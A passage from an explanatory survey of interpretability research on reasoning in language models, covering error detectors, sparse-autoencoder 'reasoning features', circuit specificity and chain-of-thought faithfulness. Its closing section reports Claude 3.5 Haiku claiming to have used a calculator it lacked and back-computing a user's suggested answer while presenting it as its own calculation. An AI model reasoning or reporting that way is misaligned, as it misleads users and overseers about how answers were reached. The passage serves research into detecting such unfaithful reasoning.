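Zhao and colleagues call the first repair a proof of concept. Stronger evidence would come from applying the same procedure to hundreds of flagged steps and counting how many it corrects. The experimenters would also need to count how many correct steps it makes wrong, and compare the results with those from suppressing equally active, unrelated features.

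### Wrong answers despite the right documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. The model may still answer incorrectly even when those passages contain the answer. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to study such failures in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of three datasets whose questions require combining several passages.

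Guo and colleagues use graphs in which each node is a token at a particular layer. The graphs for right answers contained longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on any single node. Right answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while wrong answers relied more on the early layers. Guo and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign that the model combined evidence when it answered correctly and matched the surface of the text when it didn't. Length could also contribute, since longer prompts and answers produce larger graphs with room for longer chains.

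The researchers trained a neural network to classify the graphs and tested it on answers it had not seen. Averaged over the three collections, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than that of asking the language model whether its own answer was right. Half of the test answers were wrong by design. In a system that makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms, as on the Boolean task.

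They then examined 667 questions with both relevant and distracting passages. When the model answered wrongly, the words of the question influenced one another less in the early layers. The question was more strongly connected to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. This suggests that the model had selected a passage that resembled the question before working out what the question required.

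Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the strength of the model's attention. In early layers, they strengthened attention among the question's words and weakened attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The balance of attention seems to matter for some questions, but roughly 256 answers were still wrong. Rescaling other attention connections by the same amounts would show whether the improvement depends on these particular ones.

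Of these error detectors, this one comes closest to separating reasoning from shortcuts, because matching a question to a similar-looking passage is a shortcut. But this shortcut will sometimes lead to the right passage, and the answer would then count as a success in the classifier's training data.

### A shortcut can look healthy

The same problem affects any detector trained only on whether answers are right or wrong. A perfect one would not flag Paris, even if the model reached it by a shortcut from the Eiffel Tower, but would flag Brussels, even if the model reached it by reasoning through Belgium. Its AUROC for errors would be 100%, but among correct answers it might do no better than chance at separating reasoning from shortcuts.

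Labelling every step as correct or incorrect doesn't show whether the model calculated the result or recalled it. A model may write 14 + 7 = 21 after adding the numbers or after recalling a familiar equation, and the label is "correct" in both cases.

A shortcut that works well may also show no warning signs in the measurements. A model that has often seen "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" together could produce the answer with strong features, high confidence and a direct path from the question. Zhao and colleagues expected a long or missing path from prompt to output to be a warning sign, since it might mean that the model was ignoring the prompt. A shortcut with a direct path would not show this sign. Guo and colleagues found long chains in right answers. These might be more useful for recognising reasoning, but the researchers compared the right answers only with wrong ones.

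To find out whether any of these measurements can detect reasoning, researchers would have to train and test a classifier only on correct answers, labelled by how the model reached them. They could start with the arithmetic models that Lin, Xie and colleagues trained on ordered and shuffled premises, which seem to solve some of the same problems in different ways. The classifier might only learn to tell the two models apart, so it would also have to work on other pairs trained the same way.

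## Whether "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to its vocabulary

A single internal signal that is present whenever a model reasons would be a simpler indicator than a trained classifier. Researchers have reported several, usually after comparing a model's activations on written reasoning with its activations on other text. But written reasoning also differs from other text in its wording, so a signal found this way may respond only to words such as "wait" and "therefore".

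### Features that are active around "perhaps" and "however"

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of thought. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19. To decide which features to examine, they compared the words in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with those in reference solutions to the same problems. From the words R1 used more often, they chose ten that suggest uncertainty (such as "perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively").

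Their ReasonScore ranks each feature i by how much of its activity falls near these words:

ReasonScore(i) = s(i, near) · H(i)^0.7 − s(i, elsewhere).

Here s is the feature's average activity as a share of the activity of all features, and "near" means from two tokens before a reasoning word to three after it. H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 to 1. If a feature is active around only one word, H = 0 and its first term becomes zero. If it is equally active around only two words, H = log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.30 and the first term is reduced to 43% of its full value.

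Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to match uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified single features while the model solved problems. They report a gain of 2.2 points on 500 MATH problems from one feature and 20.5% longer reasoning from another.

| Feature amplified | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
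|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 3,900 | 53.3% | 12,400 |
| 4395 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 56.7% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 56.7% | 14,100 |
| 61104 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 66.7% | 12,000 |

Feature 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME while slightly shortening the reasoning, so extra length can't explain every improvement. But that gain was only four of 30 problems. The MATH gains are probably inflated, because the researchers tried all 46 features on MATH and then reported results for the best ones on the same benchmark. In that trial, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, and eight lowered it by two to four points.

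They also checked whether the features existed before the model learned to write long chains of thought. None of the 46 appeared in an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations for ordinary text, and only 4% appeared after further training on its activations for reasoning text. With the reasoning model's activations for reasoning text, 51–60% appeared. This suggests that the features do more than detect words, since the base model would presumably also have word detectors. However, the researchers counted a feature as present only if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original, and they acknowledge that this test could miss features whose directions rotated during training.

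### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, started from types of question instead of a list of words. They asked GPT-4o to score each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 0 (answerable from memory) to 1 (needs reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into a reasoning group with school mathematics problems, and the rest went into a recall group with factual questions. At each layer, the researchers computed

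r = average state on reasoning questions − average state on recall questions,

using the residual stream at the last token of the question. The direction r separated the two groups in all four model families they tested. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's score, and in Mistral 7B the correlation was 0.75. Some of this agreement is built in, because GPT-4o's scores also determined which MMLU-Pro questions went into each group.

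Steering the model meant adding a multiple of r to its state on reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of r on recall questions, after tuning the amount on separate questions.

| Accuracy before → after | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 41.1 → 48.3% | 33.4 → 35.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 37.5 → 50.1% | 29.2 → 30.3% |
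| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 37.8 → 43.6% | 30.1 → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 19.4 → 25.0% | 19.2 → 20.1% |

The gains from steering are much larger on MMLU-Pro than on the two tests without answer options, except for Mistral's result on the reasoning questions. These are base models, which have had no training in following instructions, so part of the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from handling the multiple-choice format better.

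The best evidence that the direction affects reasoning comes from GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with the numbers and other details changed. Pushing the models towards recall reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slight push improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong, Zhou and colleagues infer that the models had memorised some of the original questions. Since the two sets use nearly the same vocabulary, a direction that reflected only wording would not obviously produce this difference. But the models may also be less sure of their answers to the altered questions, in which case any disturbance would reduce accuracy more on those questions.

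### Three criteria and two tests

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to disprove claims about single features. They define a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it is not active on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
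- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when the same reasoning is put in different words.

To find candidates, they gave models 64-token excerpts from written reasoning and from ordinary web text, and recorded each feature's highest activity in each excerpt. They ranked the features by Cohen's d,

d = (average on reasoning − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation,

and usually kept the top 100. Even these were weak detectors of reasoning text. In one setting, with features ranked by AUROC, the top 100 averaged only 67%.

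In the first test, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted about three of them into each 64-token excerpt of ordinary text, and computed d again, this time between the altered and unaltered excerpts. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the largest effect. A d of at least 0.8 is a large effect, 0.5 medium and 0.2 small.

| Share of candidates, by effect of inserted tokens | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
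|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22, mathematics | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, mathematics | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19, mathematics | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, general questions | 1% | 7% | 35% | 57% |

In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning text, 45–90% of candidates responded to the inserted tokens. Across all 22 configurations, which add three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the range was 43–96%. These figures include small effects. An average of 44% of candidates showed large effects in the main combinations, but only 1–8% did in the two Gemma 2 models.

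A feature can also have a large d even if a few words activate it less strongly than reasoning does. In the Gemma 3 12B setting in the table, inserted tokens raised the candidates' mean activity to 98% of its level on reasoning text, but the median to only 48%.

The second test covers features that the inserted tokens hardly affected. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, generates a hypothesis about what activates a feature. It then writes non-reasoning text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counts as a counterexample if the feature reaches at least half its maximum activity on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counts if activity stays below 5% of that maximum. Gemini has ten rounds to find three of each.

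One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active when the model read a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of 7. It was also active on a text about stocking a break room with coffee, which used words such as "effectively", "first" and "thoroughly". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem without that phrasing, the feature was almost inactive, even though the new version still included the subtraction of 4 from 7.

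None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations met the criteria, nor did any tested in the other eight configurations. Ma and colleagues tested at most 20 features per configuration, so 116 of the remaining candidates in the main combinations went untested.

They did not test the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues selected, but the DeepSeek results in the table come from the same model and autoencoder. ReasonScore also selects features by their activity around particular words, so its features may be even more likely to fail the first test. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) started from a reward signal instead and reported a similar result. Of the two features it interpreted, one responded to mathematical symbols and the other to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", as well as common function words.

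### Why a sparsity penalty can favour cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why autoencoders might pick up cues. They represent the model's state during reasoning as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue that recurs in reasoning, such as "wait", and g is the content, which differs from one piece of reasoning to the next. The content varies randomly and equally over n other directions, with a total strength of about b. The autoencoder has one feature for each direction, so it could represent h perfectly if there were no sparsity penalty.

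If the feature directions are orthogonal and the feature weights z carry the usual penalty λ‖z‖₁, the best solution shrinks each value towards zero by λ/2 separately, and sets any value smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue is a single large value, so it loses little. The content is spread over n values of typical size b/√n, so most of them fall below the threshold once n is large enough.

The theorem limits how much of the content's energy (its squared length) survives on average:

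share kept ≤ √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b).

Suppose λ/b is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.1b. With 100 directions, a typical value is also 0.1b, u is 1, and the bound is about 48%. With 900 directions, a typical value is only 0.033b, u is 3, and the bound is about 0.3%. A formula in the proof gives the exact shares, which are lower, at about 15% and 0.04%. In both cases, a cue of strength b would keep 0.9b, or 81% of its energy.

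The theorem gives a reason to expect features for cues, but it doesn't show that real autoencoders find nothing else. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation, not as a description of training. Reasoning probably doesn't vary equally in every direction, and an autoencoder with thousands of features could learn one for a kind of step that recurs often. The proof also doesn't require v₁ to represent a word, so if a model had a stable internal signal that it was reasoning, the penalty would preserve that signal equally well.

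### Strict criteria and single features

The second test shows that counterexamples exist but doesn't measure how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary text, so a feature could fail it and still be a useful but imperfect indicator. The counterexamples were not hard to find, though, since most features needed no more than two rounds, with five texts of each kind per round.

Some of the published counterexamples are also debatable, though the sticker problem is a fairer one. One text meant to contain no reasoning explains how to pack fragile china, but choosing steps to reach a goal is arguably reasoning. One paraphrase was supposed to preserve a writer's planning of an answer to a question on AI trends, but replaced it with a plain statement about those trends.

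A more basic limitation is that the models processed existing text instead of solving problems. A model can process "7 − 4 = 3" without subtracting anything. The tests therefore show whether a feature responds to written reasoning, which may differ from reasoning inside the model.

Looking for a single reasoning feature may also be a mistake, because information about reasoning could be spread over many features, as Ma and colleagues accept. The "Texas" features in the Dallas experiment supply the intermediate result in a two-step inference, but they would fail Ma and colleagues' criteria because they should be active on any text about Texas. The negative results are therefore evidence against a general reasoning feature, but not against circuits whose parts represent particular facts.

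*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) supports this view of reasoning as distributed. The researchers suppressed the most active features in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which disrupted both its reasoning and the formatting of its answers. In the mode where the model writes out its thinking, its output became longer and showed more signs of reflection but contained less information. The researchers conclude that the features work together rather than as a separate reasoning module.

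### Steering that starts written working

Ma and colleagues argue that steering these features can improve answers even if the features respond only to words. Amplifying a feature for "wait", for example, could make a model write "wait" more often, which may lead it to check its work. When they amplified three of their own candidate features one at a time in Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the effects of steering as minimal changes or degradations, but two of these drops are large. Strong steering can damage a model's performance in general, so the drops are weak evidence of what the features represent.

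The strongest evidence against a purely verbal explanation comes from He, Xiong and colleagues' *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026). They compared features under prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that asked for a direct answer, then amplified one of the features that differed most, only at the first token of the response. With direct prompts, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when asked to reason step by step. Its average response also grew from 17 tokens to 83, so amplifying the feature seems to make the model start writing out its working, much as the steering in COMPASS did.

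To see whether the feature tracks wording, He, Xiong and colleagues asked the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything. The feature was less active than with a direct prompt, while prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly, so it probably doesn't just respond to those words. The results fit a feature that represents a decision to write out working, because the restatement prompt forbids that.

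In another experiment, they suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B throughout step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses became slightly longer, so the features do more than make the model write at length. Suppressing 25 equally active features that don't respond to the prompt would show whether the drop in accuracy is specific to the original 25.

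The researchers call the steered feature a signal of a reasoning mode, not a direct predictor of correct answers, because stronger activity did not bring higher accuracy. Such a signal could be real and still be a poor indicator of reasoning in individual answers. It would show that a model is about to write steps, but not whether the model uses them, and it would not detect latent reasoning.

### Testing the recall direction on words alone

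The direction that Hong, Zhou and colleagues found has undergone only some of these tests. To check against superficial patterns, they showed that it separates reasoning from recall across subjects, question formats and languages. A handful of English words is therefore unlikely to explain the separation, but questions that need calculation may share numbers and symbols in any language. They did not insert trigger words into recall questions or paraphrase the reasoning questions.

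Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, came closer to such a test with a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The direction separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions of similar length with an AUROC of 100%, but a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 99.1%. The direction may still represent something other than vocabulary, but separating these two kinds of question is hardly evidence that it does.

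Nabi also compared the model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. A newly computed direction still separated the questions perfectly, but its average cosine similarity with the old one was only 0.45. An indicator based on a fixed direction might therefore stop working after further training. A similarity that low would also fall below the 0.7 threshold that Galichin and colleagues used, so the absence of their features from the base model is less informative.

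To extend the tests of Ma and colleagues to the direction, researchers could insert mathematical vocabulary into factual questions and rewrite calculations without it. Even if the direction passed, it might only indicate the type of question, because Hong, Zhou and colleagues measured it before the model began its answer. Researchers could test whether it reflects how the model reaches an answer by repeating Lan and colleagues' fine-tuning on half of a dataset and measuring the direction before and after. A shift towards recall on that half alone would be evidence that it does.

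## Whether a circuit belongs to one task

If the same components are active whenever a model answers anything, their activity on the Eiffel Tower question is no evidence of how the model reached Paris. An indicator of reasoning therefore has to be specific to reasoning. Ablation alone doesn't establish this, because switching off a component that every task needs will also impair the model's answers to two-hop questions. An experimenter who tests only two-hop questions could mistake that component for part of a two-hop circuit. The same caution applies to the syllogism and logic circuits described earlier. The weak transfer of error signatures between tasks suggests that some internal activity differs from task to task, but it doesn't identify the components responsible.

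### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* that recall and reasoning use partly separate components. They gave a model 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions and identified the layers, heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two sets. They then disabled the components associated with one kind of question and measured accuracy on both kinds.

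| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal number | −2% | −2% |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is more persuasive than a one-way effect because general damage to the model would lower both scores, and if one kind of question were more fragile, its score would fall more in both rows.

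However, there were only 30 questions of each kind. A 15% drop is therefore at most four or five answers, and a 2% drop is less than one, so the smaller figures are presumably averages over several runs.

The questions also differ in other ways besides the need to reason. One recall question asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The model could answer from memory, or by repeating the only continent in the prompt. Other reasoning questions are linguistics puzzles, such as translating into Chickasaw from a few example sentences. These are much harder to answer from memory, but are also longer and contain unfamiliar words. The "reasoning" components might therefore be ones that read information from a long prompt. The random control doesn't address this, but recall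 questions with equally long prompts would.

Fartale and colleagues report in their abstract that they found the pattern in the Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral families, but the experiments they describe used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their conclusion lists Llama and Mistral as future work. They also place recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but only three layers consistently specialised in reasoning, and two of those were early layers (1 and 2).

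### Estimating a component's importance

Comparing circuits across many tasks requires a fast way to find them. Activation patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and GPT-2 small alone has 32,491 connections. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which measures how much a small change in an activation would change the output:

score = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a.

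Here a is a component's activation on the normal prompt, a′ is its activation on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, and L is a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

This estimate fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for higher activations. If corrupting the prompt lowers the activation from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the component receives a score of zero.

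*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to solve this problem. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and normal prompts, usually five. If the activation in the example takes the values 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 on these blends, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2, close to the true change of −1.

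Relevance patching (RelP), introduced in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient with values calculated by distributing the output's score backwards through the layers, using rules designed to preserve the total. The backward pass treats attention patterns and some other quantities as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the effects of real patching, compared with 0.006 for plain attribution patching. That comparison doesn't show whether RelP is more accurate than EAP-IG.

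### Six tasks and five models

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used both methods to test whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. Their tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, working out who receives an object in a sentence, finding an object's colour in a passage, and easy and hard science exam questions. They studied five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

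For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the heads and MLP blocks by importance and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, C. The task circuit, S, contains every component that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then computed three measures:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C| / |C|,

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy,

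specificity gap = drop without the task's own circuit − average drop without another task's circuit.

Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The random components in the second formula come from outside S and are supposed to match S in number and type. The third formula compares two drops in accuracy on the same task. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowered it by 58 points on average, the gap would be 2 points.

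They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. The pattern was similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

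### Why the larger circuits overlap

The gap under EAP-IG is near zero because these circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, it includes all 28 and some attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block would presumably ruin performance on any task, so this test could hardly have found task-specific circuits even if the model had them.

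It also weakens the evidence for necessity. A matched control for Gemma's addition circuit would need 24 MLP blocks from outside the circuit, but there are only two. The random set therefore can't have had the same mix of component types, and part of the 0.56 may reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing heads. RelP selected fewer MLP blocks, and removing its circuits did only slightly more damage than removing random components.

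Li and Subramani also tested removing only the components that two tasks' circuits did not share. For most tasks, removing the components exclusive to their circuit hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. A circuit of heads and blocks can therefore be specific to one task, but the usual procedure doesn't guarantee that it will be.

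The shared components can look specialised when a researcher examines only one task. Seventeen components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B, and three of them were attention heads. One head directed 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the truth values in Boolean expressions and 47% to the names in sentences about giving. It seems to attend to the important words whatever the task, though the addition result alone might suggest that it belongs to an arithmetic circuit.

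Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, found a clearer split between general and task-specific components in GPT-2 small. They located components by comparing gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt, then restored the activity associated with different sets of them. Restoring nine attention heads in the first three layers raised the right answer's score on all 12 tasks tested. Restoring two later heads raised it only on two tasks that require a larger number, such as filling in a war's end year with one later than its start year. Another small group of late heads helped only with identifying who receives an object.

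The general heads raised scores by 0.86 to 4.51, while these specialised groups raised them by 0.32 to 0.67. If larger models are similar, the effect of removing a whole circuit would come mostly from losing general components, which could hide the effect of a smaller specialised part. An indicator would then need to exclude components that unrelated tasks also use.

### Why the neurons change from example to example

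A model can use a consistent method while reusing few neurons. Llama's arithmetic neurons respond to narrow ranges of results, so two sums can require different neurons even if the model handles both in the same way. Similarly, neurons that represent Texas should matter for a question about Dallas but not for one about the Eiffel Tower. Counting which neurons recur misses a method that applies the same steps to different content.

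The parts of a circuit that recur across examples may reflect the wording of the task. Li and Subramani repeated their tests with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred in sentences about giving, but removing each sentence's own most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

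Choosing which components to monitor is a practical problem for an indicator. A researcher can specify heads and blocks in advance, but those may be active on every task. The neurons or features that carry out a particular step may be specific to one task, but the researcher might not know which ones to monitor until after analysing the question. Some of the recurring neurons could still help, since removing them reduced accuracy on most tasks.

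### Different methods, different circuits

A further difficulty is that EAP-IG and RelP often disagree about which components form a task's circuit. Li and Subramani compared circuits with the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. It ranges from 0 to 1. If two circuits have 50 components each and share 19, there are 81 different components in total, and the index is 19/81, or 0.23. If they share 36, it is 36/64, or 0.56.

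For heads and blocks, Li and Subramani found that the circuits EAP-IG and RelP identified for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 under EAP-IG and about 0.38 under RelP. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. A researcher who reports that "the addition circuit" was active may be describing components that another method would mostly leave out.

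Even a single method can find different circuits for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of a single task. The paper measures overlap in connections rather than components, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 0.56 for different tasks, but they show that an overlap score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

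Overlap can also be a poor guide to what circuits do. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than those from an earlier method, although both overlapped heavily with circuits found by intervention. Conversely, in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), circuits for tasks such as grammar did not overlap especially strongly with one another but were more alike in which tasks they could perform. A better comparison is to run the model on one task with only the other task's circuit intact, as *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does. EAP-IG and RelP might find different parts of the same computation, or two sets of components that can each produce the answer.

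### Circuit stability

Consistency might be useful for a different purpose, which is to predict whether a model will generalise. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, argues that a model with a general method should use similar components on different versions of a task. Instead of deciding which connections belong to the circuit, Sun gives every connection e a score,

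c(e) = average of (loss without e − normal loss),

where a higher loss means worse performance. Stability is the average rank correlation between these scores for different subtasks. It is 1 if the subtasks rank the connections in the same order and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Sun estimates the scores with EAP-IG and tests the idea in three case studies.

The first is addition in Gemma 2 2B, with 64 subtasks defined by the number of digits in each number. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five groups, including one where the first number was longer and another where the second was. Since the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, a general method should work equally well in both cases. The model got 70% right when it added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but 47% when the order was reversed. Accuracy also fell from 67% for two six-digit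 numbers to 22% when the second number had seven digits, and these two subtasks were also in different groups.

In the second case study, Sun tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on evaluating Boolean expressions. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not", but the model used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions with "and", brackets can change the value. The model again used different circuits, but its performance was more stable. A change of circuit can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on whether the task requires it.

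The third experiment uses questions about sport, such as whether a footballer could have scored a touchdown. Chain-of-thought prompting increased both accuracy and circuit stability in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Sun divided the questions at random, so the result measures how much the circuit varies between samples, not between kinds of problem. Prompts with worked reasoning also share more text, which could make their circuits more similar even if the reasoning has no effect.

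Circuit stability also has the specificity problem, because Sun compares subtasks of one task with each other but never with an unrelated task. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 addition subtasks formed a single group, but the components responsible could be ones that the model uses for everything. Such general components should raise most of the correlations, so they matter less in a comparison between levels of stability. The split between subtasks with a longer first number and those with a longer second number is therefore more informative than a high average would be.

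Another reason for caution comes from Li and Subramani, who tracked OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, during training. Component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on most of the tasks, and then declined. Their measure isn't identical to Sun's, but the result shows that a model can use the same components consistently without being able to solve the problem.

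A stable circuit could also implement a shortcut. The models that added and subtracted numbers in the order they appeared might have used the same components on every problem, including those where calculating in that order gave the wrong answer.

### Longer problems and different routes

Neither Li and Subramani nor Sun tested specificity on long reasoning problems. Li and Subramani used tasks that require only a short answer, and they acknowledge that multi-step tasks or larger models might give different results. Sun's chain-of-thought study involved written reasoning, but its statements about sport need few reasoning steps.

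Some evidence comes from tasks that require more reasoning. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated steps. In two models, these circuits included a large share of the components they use to judge properties of text, such as grammar and similarity of meaning. For written deductions, Nguyen and colleagues found that how specific the heads were depended on the model. Removing the heads for one kind of decision affected general knowledge about as little as removing random heads in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, but did more damage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. In a long solution, the relevant heads may change from step to step, so a single circuit for the whole problem could be too broad.

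These studies compare tasks, but an indicator of reasoning has to distinguish reasoning from shortcuts within the same task. None of the studies measured whether a circuit is specific in that way. A circuit specific to landmark questions could still combine reasoning and shortcuts.

Researchers could adapt the specificity gap to test this, using correct answers already known to come from either reasoning or a shortcut. They could find a circuit for each group of answers, remove each circuit in turn, and measure accuracy on both groups. If removing each circuit mainly lowered accuracy on its own group, each circuit would be specific to one way of reaching the answer.

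## Internal computation compared with written reasoning

A model that writes out its steps can solve the Eiffel Tower question one hop at a time. It first writes that the tower is in France, then that the capital of France is Paris. The second step needs only one lookup, because "France" is already in the text. Researchers therefore have to ask how the model produced each step.

When a model writes a reasoning step, a circuit may be computing that step, or the model may be copying it from earlier text, such as a hint in the question. The model may also have computed its answer before writing anything, in which case the step only justifies an answer it would have given anyway. The text can be identical in all three cases. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness and from whether the model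 reasoned at all, since a model can reason one way and describe another.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three calculations that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out. In the first, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. The model wrote that the root was 0.8, and the graph showed a matching computation based on the square root of 64.

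The second problem replaced the root with the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot compute directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed Claude guessing the answer, with no sign of a calculation.

In the third case, the user asked about the same cosine but added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

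Claude wrote 0.8 in both the first and third cases, and only the graphs show that it computed the number differently. The third case also shows that a model can reason even when its text is unfaithful. Claude computed 4 ÷ 5 and used the result, a real intermediate step that differed from the one it described.

The evidence for the invented calculation is the weakest of the three. Attribution graphs are incomplete, so failing to find a calculation in one is less conclusive than finding it.

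### When the final answer becomes available

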